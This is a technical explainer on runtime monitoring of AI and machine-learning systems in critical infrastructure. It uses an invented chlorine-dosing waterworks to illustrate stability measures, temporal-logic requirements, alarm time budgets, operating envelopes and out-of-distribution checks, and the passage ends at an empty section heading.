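# Monitoring AI systems in critical infrastructure, and the stability signals regulators would need

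## Where AI runs in critical infrastructure and what a monitor does

Critical infrastructure means the services that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, sewage treatment and transport. Governments define the list differently, but a failure in any of these services can injure people or cut off supply to a whole region. The companies and public bodies that operate them now use machine-learning models to forecast and to plan maintenance, and some have started to test AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task without a person prompting each one. A runtime monitor is a component that watches such a system while it operates and raises an alarm or triggers a response when a stated condition no longer holds. Operators need one because nobody can check every output by hand, and a model that worked well when it was approved may stop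 doing so.

The physical side of infrastructure depends on operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and signals. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, also counts building management and fire control systems as OT. Unlike an error in office computing, a wrong output in OT moves something physical. For example, a valve that opens by mistake lets water through until someone corrects the error.

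### Where the models sit

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the devices connected directly to the physical process up to the company's business network.

| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process automatically | Lightweight pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing loads or holding a known safe state |
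| 2: local supervisory | Operators' screens and the SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition) behind them | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems that coordinate a site, and historians, which store past readings | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary company IT | Language models and agents for office workflow, and analysis of OT data alongside IT data |

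Predictive models typically belong to levels 0 to 3 and large language models to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. The list includes potential uses as well as established ones. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, uses predictive models daily. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools that its staff already use. One estimates how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other estimates how much power large flexible customers will draw. The tools forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, as well as the next day and the next week, and update these forecasts every hour. They average the results of seven kinds of model and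 add a separate neural network for some extreme weather. The document lists language models only under potential uses.

In *ISO 2025 Year in Review*, Mainzer (2025), the chief executive of California's grid operator, reported a pilot that uses language models to manage and coordinate requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how it works. Staff process hundreds of outages a day, reading each request, looking up its history and calculating the outage's effect on the grid. In the pilot, one agent extracts keywords from the requests and their free-form notes and flags possible discrepancies. Another searches past outages for similar cases, and others compile nightly summaries. In July 2025 operators were testing four agents one at a time, and the supplier hoped to have the pilot inside the outage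 management application by December. Mainzer's year-end review still called it a pilot. The operator chose staff time as its first measure of success, which is reasonable for a business case but would not reveal a discrepancy that the software failed to flag.

The public record for water is thinner, and much of it comes from suppliers. Wastewater Digest's *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater operations* describes a 31-month research project that will turn plant data into real-time guidance for operators, with pilots at two American treatment plants. WaterWorld's *Usalco launches digital solutions division to expand AI-driven water treatment optimization* covers a tool that lets operators model a change in chemical dose before they make it. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* describes a more ambitious product, announced at a 2026 trade conference, that keeps learning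 and continuously optimises a plant alongside its existing controls. This is a vendor's account of its own product, which is weaker evidence than a utility's report of using it.

As of October 2026, the typical deployment is still modest. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities are using AI to forecast demand and set maintenance priorities, and that uneven or unauditable outputs are limiting broader use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. More autonomous systems for the grid are mostly still being researched. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the US Department of Energy's July 2026 awards included money for an agent system for distribution grids, the local networks that deliver power to customers.

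### Advice and control

Most of these tools advise an operator, who has time to compare a forecast with other readings or ignore it before acting. When a model controls equipment directly, its output goes to a pump or a breaker without that review. CISA urges caution with these active systems because a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

The gap helps only if the person uses it. An operator who has accepted the last 500 recommendations without a correction will probably accept the next one too, and by then the advisory model is in effect a controller with a short delay. CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it, and may lose the manual skills they would need to take over. The label "decision support" therefore matters less than how long a person has to respond and how often that person overrules the model.

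Operators are also under steady pressure to give AI systems control, largely because of speed. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, count about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, too fast for staff to assess each reading. Cost is another reason. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. When the researchers modelled one bitterly cold week in Europe, the software more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. These results cover only a single modelled week, but they will interest grid operators who are short of capacity.

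### An invented waterworks

At a hypothetical waterworks, a model sets the chlorine dose every 5 minutes, based on the water's flow, temperature and turbidity (cloudiness). It makes 288 decisions a day, or 105,120 a year. The model controls the dosing, because nobody approves individual doses.

Too little chlorine leaves pathogens in the water, and too much harms the people who drink it. Water takes 30 minutes to flow from the dosing point to the tank outlet, where an analyser measures the chlorine, and another 60 minutes to reach the first customer. Laboratory tests for bacteria come back a day later.

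Suppose the model sets a bad dose and keeps repeating it. It will have made six more decisions by the time the affected water reaches the analyser, and eighteen by the time the water reaches the first tap, 90 minutes after the original error. The result of a laboratory sample from the tank outlet would arrive about 23 hours after people began drinking the water.

### Why approval before launch is not enough

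Suppose a regulator tested this invented model thoroughly and approved it in spring. The approval is based on the plant, the river and the software as they were then, and all of them can change.

The plant may change first. If the waterworks starts drawing on a second source, the same turbidity reading may call for a different dose. Engineers call this drift, meaning a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can make a model less accurate. ERCOT expects to create and tune its models continuously because the grid is changing, sometimes very fast.

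Weather can push a model's inputs outside its training data in an afternoon, while drift does so over months. A flood may raise turbidity far above any level in the training data, and testing before launch will have shown little about how the model behaves at those levels. RAND raises the same concern about the grid, where an AI system could make erratic decisions during a natural disaster or other emergency that its training data represents poorly. People also need the service most during such emergencies.

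The software can also change after approval. Sean Kelly, chief executive of the forecasting firm Amperon, told the trade publication Utility Dive that its short-term modelling runs every hour and retrains continuously. That may be a strength in a forecast, but if a controller retrained this way, the plant would be running a different model from the one the regulator approved. Suppliers can cause the same mismatch. CISA notes that some OT devices now arrive with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. It advises operators to obtain explicit details of the AI features by contract and to keep the power to disable them.

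An operator could address part of this by freezing the model. That prevents changes from retraining and supplier updates, but the model can no longer adapt, and the river and neighbouring operators can still change. In a working paper, RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and raised the number of operators who had AI. The performance of the whole grid began to decline because operators without AI struggled to understand the unexpected actions of those with it. This is only a simulation, but it suggests a kind of failure that testing one system in isolation would miss.

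### The parts of a monitor and how to measure it

Any monitor has four parts. The signal is the quantity it measures, the limit is the value or pattern that counts as trouble, the alarm is the message that the signal has crossed the limit, and the response is the action that follows. At the hypothetical waterworks, the signal might be the chlorine reading at the tank outlet, and the limit might be a range that engineers set in advance. A reading outside that range triggers an alarm in the control room, and the response is to switch to a fallback, which is the simpler controller, fixed setting or human operator that takes over when staff or software disengage the AI system.

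The choice of signal determines how early an alarm can come. A monitor on the dose can raise an alarm before the pump acts, leaving the full 90 minutes before the water reaches the first customer. A monitor on the analyser leaves only 60, because the water takes 30 minutes to travel through the pipe to it. But the analyser measures the water, while the monitor on the dose checks only a number that may look normal and still be wrong for that day's river. Detection delay, the time between the start of a problem and the alarm, can be far longer than minutes in practice. ERCOT reported in 2025 that its rule-based checks on market prices could leave some errors undetected for more than six months.

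An engineer counts a monitor's mistakes by comparing its alarms with demands, the occasions when the monitor should act because the model it watches (the supervised model) has failed or is about to fail. The monitor makes a mistake when it raises an alarm without a demand (a false alarm) or fails to raise one when there is a demand (a missed alarm). For a given signal, tightening the limit generally reduces missed alarms but increases false ones.

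The burden of false alarms is easy to underestimate when a system makes so many decisions. Suppose the hypothetical monitor checks every dose and raises a false alarm on only one in 1,000. Over 105,120 decisions a year, that is about 105 false alarms, or two a week. If the waterworks has four events that year that do warrant an alarm, and the monitor catches them all, about one alarm in 27 is genuine. Staff on shift would soon learn to assume that an alarm is false. Largely for this reason, CISA asks operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. It also warns that alarm errors distract staff and can lead to further human error.

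Missed alarms are harder to count than false ones. A false alarm is recorded when somebody investigates and finds nothing wrong, but a missed alarm goes unnoticed unless the plant later obtains the ground truth, the correct answer against which to check an output. At the waterworks, the bacterial test can reveal too little chlorine a day later, but it can't reveal an overdose, because overdosed water would also test clean. The plant depends on the analyser to detect overdoses. If the monitor uses the same analyser, a faulty reading can both cause a missed alarm and hide it.

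## How to specify a monitor for a high-stakes system

Before the system runs, a specification sets what the monitor measures, which values indicate a problem, and who must do what by when. Operators and regulators often begin by asking for a "stable" system, but the word can mean at least four different properties, and a monitor for one can miss the loss of another.

### Four meanings of stability

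Repeatability means that the same input gives the same output. Engineers can measure it by replaying one recorded input many times and noting the largest difference between the outputs. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the stringent requirements of infrastructure. But a repeatable model can be wrong every time. The invented dosing model would be perfectly repeatable if it set 0.1 mg/l of chlorine for every kind of water.

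Sensitivity is how far the output moves when an input changes slightly. The usual measure is the percentage change in the output divided by the percentage change in the input. If turbidity rises by 5% and the model raises the dose by 5%, from 1.20 to 1.26 mg/l, the ratio is 1. If the same 5% rise on a colder day pushed the dose from 1.20 to 1.80 mg/l, the ratio would be 10, and ordinary noise in the turbidity meter could swing the dose by half, even though the model would still be perfectly repeatable. A ratio near zero can also be a problem, because a model that doesn't respond to turbidity won't adjust the dose when a flood muddies the water.

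Steadiness of error over time is harder to measure because it requires ground truth. The plant works out afterwards what dose the water required, averages the model's error for the month, and divides that by the average error at approval. If the average error was 0.05 mg/l at approval in spring and 0.15 mg/l in autumn, after the plant added a second source that changed the water, the ratio is 3. Replaying old inputs would not reveal this increase, because the model is unchanged and would give the same doses as before.

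A closed loop is stable if the plant returns to its set-point, or target value, after a disturbance. This depends on the model and the plant together. The dosing model described so far has no loop, because it reads only flow, temperature and turbidity. Suppose engineers also feed it the chlorine reading from the tank outlet, with a set-point of 1.0 mg/l, and every 5 minutes it adjusts the dose by the full difference between the set-point and the reading. The reading drops to 0.8 mg/l, so the model adds 0.2 mg/l. Water takes 30 minutes to reach the analyser, so the next five readings are also 0.8, and the model adds 0.2 each time. The dose has climbed to 2.0 mg/l before the first correction reaches the analyser (ignoring any chlorine that the water uses up on the way). The model then cuts the dose just as late, and 50 minutes after its first correction it has stopped dosing altogether. It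 would still pass tests of repeatability and sensitivity, because the same reading always produces the same correction and a change of 0.2 mg/l in the reading changes the dose by 0.2 mg/l.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a loop will settle by finding a Lyapunov function, a formula that gives every state of the plant a number, which is zero at the set-point and positive everywhere else. If the number keeps falling from any starting state, the plant must return to the set-point, like a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. The squared distance from the set-point is a common first candidate. In the example, it starts at 0.04 (0.2 squared) and reaches 1.0 when the strongest dose arrives at the analyser. That rise alone doesn't prove instability, because another formula might fall, but the swings in the example are plainly growing. A better formula would also count the water still in the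 tank.

A proof of stability does not guarantee safety. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, warns that a stable controller may faithfully carry out an unsafe objective. A loop that settled at 0.1 mg/l would be stable but would leave pathogens in the water, so engineers have to derive the limits from the hazard.

### From a hazard to a limit

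One hazard at the invented waterworks is that parasites survive because the chlorine is too weak or has too little time to work. Disinfection depends on the chlorine concentration multiplied by the contact time in minutes. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, list the product needed to inactivate 99.9% of the cysts of *Giardia*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. These tables apply to plants that use unfiltered surface water, while plants that filter their water may also count what the filters remove. Suppose the plant has to rely on chlorine alone.

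At 20 °C and pH 7, the table requires a product of 54 when the concentration is 0.6 mg/l. Water that still holds 0.6 mg/l when it reaches the first customer, after 90 minutes, just meets that (0.6 × 90 = 54). At 5 °C the required product is 162, so the plant needs three times the concentration, 1.8 mg/l. A monitor with one fixed limit would therefore be wrong for part of the year.

Those concentrations apply at the first customer, but the analyser is at the tank outlet, 60 minutes upstream, and chlorine keeps reacting in the pipe. If engineers allow 0.2 mg/l for that loss (an invented figure), the limits at the analyser become 0.8 mg/l in warm water and 2.0 mg/l in cold. Both limits depend on assumptions about temperature, pH, contact time and loss in the pipe, so the specification has to record those assumptions too.

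The legal limit for low chlorine works as a test of compliance but would be far too loose as an alarm. Under eCFR's *§ 141.72 Disinfection*, the chlorine in water entering the distribution network can't stay below 0.2 mg/l for more than 4 hours. In the example, people would have been drinking that water for 3 hours before the plant broke the rule. For overdosing, J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024) reproduces the federal maximum of 4.0 mg/l. The invented plant sets its alarm at 3.0 mg/l to leave some room.

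### Writing the operating envelope

The assumptions behind the limits belong in the operating envelope, the stated conditions for which engineers designed the AI system and a regulator approved it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls labels such as "indoor operation" insufficient because they omit variables that affect risk, and "river water" would be insufficient for the same reason. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an envelope into the range of each parameter and the relations between parameters. For example, an aircraft's altitude has a range, while its landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Experts can often state the ranges but may find the relations almost impossible to define in advance.

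The waterworks shows why separate ranges for temperature and flow aren't enough. At the usual flow, water at 5 °C is acceptable, with 1.8 mg/l of chlorine at the first customer. A doubled flow, perhaps from a burst main, cuts the contact time to 45 minutes. That might also seem acceptable at 20 °C, where the water needs about 1.3 mg/l. But if the main bursts when the water is at 5 °C, no concentration within the federal maximum of 4.0 mg/l is enough. Even 4.0 mg/l for 45 minutes gives a product of only 180, while the table already requires 182 at 3.0 mg/l, and the requirement rises with concentration. Temperature and flow are each within their own range, so the envelope also needs a rule for the two combined.

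### A requirement in signal temporal logic

"Chlorine must not stay low for long" leaves open how low and how long. Signal temporal logic is a notation that settles both, and Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe software that turns its formulas into monitors. The requirement for warm water at the tank outlet could read:

$$G\,F_{[0,10]}\,(c \geq 0.8)$$

Here *c* is the chlorine reading in mg/l, and the bracket on the right holds a condition that is true or false at each moment. *F* ("finally") means that the condition holds at least once within a window, which the small [0,10] sets as now until 10 minutes from now. *G* ("globally") means that everything to its right holds at every moment. The whole formula requires that chlorine never stay below 0.8 mg/l for longer than 10 minutes. The federal rule has the same form, with 0.2 mg/l and 240 minutes.

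Such a formula also yields a robustness value, the margin by which the requirement holds. For a single reading, the margin is the reading minus the limit. *F* takes the largest margin in its window, and *G* takes the smallest margin over the whole record. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which a positive value means the requirement holds, a negative value means it is violated, and zero is inconclusive.

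Suppose the analyser gives seven readings 5 minutes apart: 1.10, 0.95, 0.78, 0.76, 0.84, 0.97 and 1.05 mg/l. Each 10-minute window contains three of them.

| Readings in the window | Highest reading | Margin over 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10, 0.95, 0.78 | 1.10 | +0.30 |
| 0.95, 0.78, 0.76 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| 0.78, 0.76, 0.84 | 0.84 | +0.04 |
| 0.76, 0.84, 0.97 | 0.97 | +0.17 |
| 0.84, 0.97, 1.05 | 1.05 | +0.25 |

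The smallest margin is +0.04, so the requirement is barely met. Without *F*, no low reading would be allowed, and the lowest one (0.76) would violate the requirement with a margin of −0.04. Yamaguchi and colleagues give a similar example of a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. One run passes with a robustness of +0.048, and another exceeds the limit, with a robustness of −0.198. The margin is more useful than a pass-or-fail result because staff can see it shrink before anything goes wrong.

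This formula depends on future readings, so a monitor can't evaluate it straight away. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) addresses cases like this, where the record so far may be too short to decide. The solution in *RTAMT* is to wait until the window closes and then check whether chlorine was at or above 0.8 mg/l at least once in the last 10 minutes. This gives the same answer, but 10 minutes late.

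Requirements with an "if" in them need extra care because they can be met without the model doing anything. "If turbidity exceeds 10 units, the dose rises within 5 minutes" holds throughout a dry summer in which turbidity stays below 10. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe an extension of the logic that separates inputs from outputs, and so identifies when a requirement was met only because its condition never occurred. Without it, an operator could report months of positive margins that provide no evidence of how the model handles a flood.

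### The time budget

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. The specification therefore has to satisfy an inequality:

signal lag + detection delay + switching time < time to harm

Engineers in the process industries call the right-hand side the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the time from the failure to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did nothing. According to IET's *SIF Response Time Calculations* (2026), a webinar for engineers, the main functional safety standards require a safety function to respond within that time.

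Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, measured the available time from the alarm limit instead. They divided the difference between that limit and the hazardous value by the reading's rate of change, then checked the result in a simulation. They studied three cases at a chemical plant: a compressor with an alarm at 80 °C and a maximum of 120 °C, rising pressure in a column, and a falling liquid level. In all three, the time left was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends as a minimum for an operator to detect a problem, understand it, decide and act. They concluded that an alarm to a person was not an effective safeguard in these cases.

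The waterworks has more time, but it has to do more than correct the dose. When the alarm sounds, up to 45 minutes of badly dosed water is already on its way to customers. That water has to be stopped, for example by a valve just ahead of the first customer that diverts it to waste. Federal rules already require unfiltered plants to have either backup equipment that keeps disinfection going or an automatic shut-off below 0.2 mg/l. The State can rule out the shut-off if it would endanger health or interfere with firefighting, so closing the valve on a false alarm is also a hazard. The invented plant therefore gives its shift supervisor 20 minutes to test the water by hand and cancel the closure before the valve closes automatically.

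| Step | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Water travels from the dosing point to the analyser | 30 | 30 |
| Wait for the next reading, at most | 5 | 35 |
| Two more low readings confirm the fault | 10 | 45 |
| Supervisor may cancel | 20 | 65 |
| Valve closes | 5 | 70 |

The total is 70 minutes, against a time to harm of 90. Whether a 20-minute margin is enough depends partly on how the equipment ages. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, describes a common rule of thumb that the response should take less than half the process safety time, which he counts from when the safety function trips. The waterworks fails that test, because its response takes 40 of the 60 minutes that remain once underdosed water reaches the analyser. But Dearden finds the rule somewhat arbitrary and suggests estimating how much each component will slow down. A timer won't slow down noticeably.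 If the valve slows by 7% a year, his default for equipment prone to fouling, it will take about 10 minutes to close after ten years, bringing the total to 75 minutes, which is still within the 90 available.

If the flow doubled, the water would reach the analyser in 15 minutes and the first customer in 45, but the full sequence would take 55 minutes and so finish too late. The envelope therefore has to cap the flow even in warm water, where a stronger dose could make up for the shorter contact time.

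### The complete specification

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that each monitored condition should state five things:

- the assumption or constraint under watch
- the signal and how often it updates
- the threshold or decision rule
- the response and its deadline
- the authority responsible for confirming or resolving the event

The template has no field for the hazard. Akintoye and Harrow describe an older practice in which a team records the cause, consequence, response time and operator's action for every alarm. This practice is worth keeping because an engineer who finds a limit of 0.8 mg/l five years later, with no reason attached, may well loosen it to stop the false alarms.

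The specification must also cover the monitor's own failure. Monitors can fail through stale readings, wrong thresholds, interrupted service or too many alerts, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that critical local protection must keep working when a central monitor fails. US drinking-water rules have dealt with part of this for decades. Plants must check a continuous chlorine analyser against a hand sample at least every five days, unless the State approves another protocol. If the analyser breaks, staff may sample by hand every 4 hours instead, for no more than five working days. Plants must also record turbidity at individual filters every 15 minutes, and eCFR's *§ 141.174 Filtration sampling requirements* allows the same substitute if a meter breaks.

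Four hours between samples is much too long for a 90-minute budget. The invented plant therefore removes the model's control of dosing as soon as the analyser fails, and staff then take samples every 15 minutes, matching the detection delay in the budget. The plant also treats a frozen reading as a failure, because an analyser stuck at 1.0 mg/l would satisfy the formula indefinitely. If an analyser drifted while its readings kept changing, the drift would go undetected until the next calibration.

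This is the full specification for the invented waterworks:

| Field | Too little chlorine | Too much chlorine | Water outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Parasites survive | Chlorine harms customers | The model sets a dose for conditions nobody approved |
| Assumption | The dose disinfects the water within 90 minutes | Chlorine stays below 4.0 mg/l | Source, temperature, pH, flow and turbidity match the approval |
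| Signal and update rate | Chlorine at the tank outlet, every 5 minutes | Chlorine at the tank outlet, every 5 minutes | Plant meters, before each dose |
| Threshold | Below 0.8 mg/l for longer than 10 minutes (2.0 mg/l if the water is colder than 20 °C) | Any reading above 3.0 mg/l | Below 5 °C, above pH 7, less than 90 minutes to the first customer, turbidity above the training data, or a new source |
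| Response and deadline | Fallback sets the dose at once; valve closes within 25 minutes of the alarm unless the supervisor cancels | Same as for too little chlorine | Fallback sets the next dose, within 5 minutes |
| Authority | Shift supervisor, who also tells the State by the next business day if chlorine fell below 0.2 mg/l | Shift supervisor | Shift supervisor; the water-quality manager approves any return to the model |
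| If the monitor fails | After 10 minutes without a reading, or an hour with no change: fallback doses, staff sample every 15 minutes | Same as for too little chlorine | A missing meter reading counts as outside the envelope |

### When the envelope resists specification

A serious objection is that the envelope will be least complete where the operator needs it most. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They observe that engineers mostly turn to machine learning where nobody can fully specify the operating domain. If the waterworks could write down every condition of the river and the right dose for each, it could program those rules and do without the model.

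Dario and colleagues accept that engineers can still set conditions on the whole system, such as position, speed and weather, but these conditions don't always capture what affects the model's output. A landing can meet every stated condition and still produce an image that the model misreads. Detectors of unusual inputs are therefore useful alongside the stated conditions.

Another reply is to derive the envelope from records. Christensen and colleagues' method uses each recorded condition that belongs in the envelope as an anchor point. A new condition scores close to 1 if it lies near an anchor and close to 0 if it lies far from all of them. Scores from several anchors combine, so two anchors that each give 0.5 produce 0.75 (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). The condition counts as inside if its combined score reaches a threshold set from separate data and an agreed rate of wrongly excluding acceptable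 conditions. If a condition known to be unacceptable scores too high, the method shrinks the region around the anchor that contributes most. The researchers validated the method on synthetic problems and one real aviation case.

Deriving the operating envelope from plant records can capture relations that an expert would miss, such as the one between temperature and flow. But the records only show the conditions in which the plant has run, and someone still has to decide which of those hours were acceptable. Floods are rare in the records, so the method would probably put most of them outside the envelope. This is cautious, but the model would then hand control to the staff in the conditions that are also hardest for them.

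*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes specifying contracts at the boundary of each component instead of specifying the model's inner workings. Each contract states what the component assumes about its inputs and what its outputs should satisfy. When an assumption fails, the component reports "unknown" or "degraded" instead of passing on a confident answer. The paper is a research agenda, so it offers no evidence yet that such contracts work in a plant. The idea is easy to apply to the dosing model, though, which would not output a dose when the turbidity meter was offline.

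The waterworks is a favourable case for this reply because an instrument can measure the quantity that matters. Engineers can't list every state of the river, but they can say how much chlorine the water needs at the tank outlet. A camera-based system has no such instrument. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) deals with monitors that receive only images, while the safety conditions concern distances and speeds. The paper proposes training a model to predict the quantities used in the conditions, so that engineers can change a condition without retraining. The monitor then depends on a learned estimate, which has its own errors.

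The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a complete list of acceptable inputs than to a limit on a measurable result. Waiting for the result takes time, which is acceptable at the waterworks but not on an aircraft about to land. Where harm follows within seconds, operators have to rely on an envelope they know is incomplete, and it makes sense to start with a narrow one and widen it only as evidence comes in.

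## Checking each input and output

An incomplete operating envelope will let some bad decisions through, so operators need additional checks. Dario and colleagues divide monitors that judge individual decisions into three kinds. An envelope monitor checks the system's operating conditions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether an input is unlike the model's training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the model's internal values or output for signs that a particular answer is wrong.

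Published work uses the labels loosely. Many "OOD detectors" read the model's internal values, and Dario and colleagues class these detectors as OMS monitors because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual input or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly. Envelope and OOD monitors can reject an input before the model runs, while an OMS monitor can only do so after the model has at least partly processed it.

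### Rules about operating conditions

An envelope monitor compares instrument readings with written limits and outputs a yes or a no. The waterworks' specification already includes one, for water outside the envelope. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can verify them and a regulator can certify them, which is much harder with a learned monitor.

The approach fails when no simple instrument can measure what the check depends on. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) compares an industrial robot with a car's emergency brake. The robot can avoid people by comparing its braking distance with the distance that a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. The car can't use the same rule, because it should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and the laser can't tell them apart. Stopping for every obstacle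 would make the car far less useful.

### Checks from physics

An envelope monitor is also only as reliable as its instruments. Physical laws provide a way to check both the instruments and the model's output without any learned component.

A mass balance compares what goes into a process with what comes out or stays inside. Suppose the invented plant treats 500 cubic metres of water an hour at a dose of 1.2 mg/l (1.2 grams per cubic metre). It should then use 600 grams of chlorine an hour. If the scales under the chlorine cylinders show that only 300 grams were used in an hour, either the pump is delivering half the dose or one of the instruments is wrong. The check needs a tolerance because scales and flow meters have errors, but a tolerance of 10% would miss a dose that was 5% short.

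A rate-of-change limit restricts how far a value may move between readings. A river doesn't warm from 8 to 15 °C in 5 minutes, so a jump like that points to a faulty sensor, even though both temperatures are inside the envelope. The same limit can apply to the dose. If the dose doubles in one step while flow, temperature and turbidity barely change, something is probably wrong. But the temperature limit would never catch a sensor that drifts by 0.1 °C a day.

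A second sensor can reveal slow drift in the first, unless both drift the same way, as may happen when meters foul together in the same dirty water. If two meters disagree, operators know that one is faulty but not which one. A third lets them go with the majority.

*Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (Cerar, Sodin and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical check on the Slovenian power grid. Software calculates line flows and voltages from a model of the grid, compares them with field measurements, and aborts its assessment if the average deviation exceeds 5%. But an average can hide a single bad reading. If one of 20 measurements were off by 50% and the others matched exactly, the average deviation would be 2.5%, below the threshold.

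Such checks can be light enough to run outside the control computer. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) describes one that runs in a network switch. The switch compares process variables with prior knowledge of how the process should behave and can trigger a shutdown. The paper reports high detection accuracy at a laboratory-scale water treatment plant.

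Checking decisions against physical laws won't catch those that are possible but bad. For example, a dose of 0.5 mg/l in cold water breaks no physical law, but it would leave parasites alive.

### Distance from the training data

An OOD monitor takes the model's input, computes how far it lies from the training data, and rejects it if the distance exceeds a limit. The simplest version checks each reading separately, and so misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure in statistics, takes combinations into account:

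$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Here *x* is the list of current readings and *μ* is the list of their averages in the training data. *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. Its inverse, *Σ*⁻¹, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data varied little.

Suppose that in the waterworks' training data, temperature averaged 12 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and turbidity averaged 4 units with a standard deviation of 1. Winter rain muddies the river, so cold water tends to be cloudy and the correlation between the two readings, *ρ*, is −0.8. With only two readings, the formula becomes:

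$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Each *z* is the number of standard deviations between a reading and its average.

| Reading | *z* for temperature | *z* for turbidity | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C, 6 units | −2 | +2 | (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4 |
| 18 °C, 6 units | +2 | +2 | (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40 |

If the training data follow a bell curve, 1% of normal readings have a *d*² above 9.2. A monitor with that limit accepts the cold, cloudy water and rejects the warm, cloudy water, although every reading in the table is two standard deviations from its average. The warm case might be a summer storm, an algal bloom or a faulty turbidity meter, and staff would have to find out which. Even if conditions never changed, the monitor would produce about three false alarms a day, because 1% of 288 decisions is 2.9.

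The formula goes wrong when normal operation has more than one pattern. If the plant alternated between a clear river at 2 units and a cloudy one at 10, the average would be 6, and the monitor would calculate a distance of zero for a turbidity of 6 even if the plant had never treated such water. One remedy is to fit several bell curves instead of one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists this approach among the ways to model a robot's healthy operation.

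### Signs that the answer is wrong

An OMS monitor needs the model to have started work. The most familiar example reads the confidence of a classifier, a model that chooses between fixed answers. The classifier gives each answer a raw score *s*, and the softmax formula converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest is the confidence:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \max_i p_i$$

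Suppose the dosing model chose between a low, a normal and a high dose, with raw scores of 2, 5 and 1. The exponentials are 7.4, 148.4 and 2.7, so the normal dose gets 148.4 / 158.5, or 0.94. A monitor that rejects anything below 0.9 would accept it.

But the confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. Raw scores of −10, −7 and −11 also give 0.94, even though the model scored every dose far lower. The confidence measures how far the leading answer is ahead of the others, and all the answers may be wrong. Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so an operator can't rely on the raw figure to detect failures.

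The dosing model outputs a number, so softmax doesn't apply to it. Dario and colleagues list other OMS methods that could. Engineers could train five versions of the model and compare their answers. Answers ranging from 1.18 to 1.22 mg/l would pass, but a range of 0.8 to 1.9 would show that the training data don't determine the right dose for that input. Engineers could also check successive outputs for consistency, as some vision monitors do to detect objects that vanish between two frames. Or they could record the model's internal values when its answers are correct and reject later values far from them. The Mahalanobis distance can measure this gap, with internal values in place of sensor readings, but this kind of monitor can fail along with the model.

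### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

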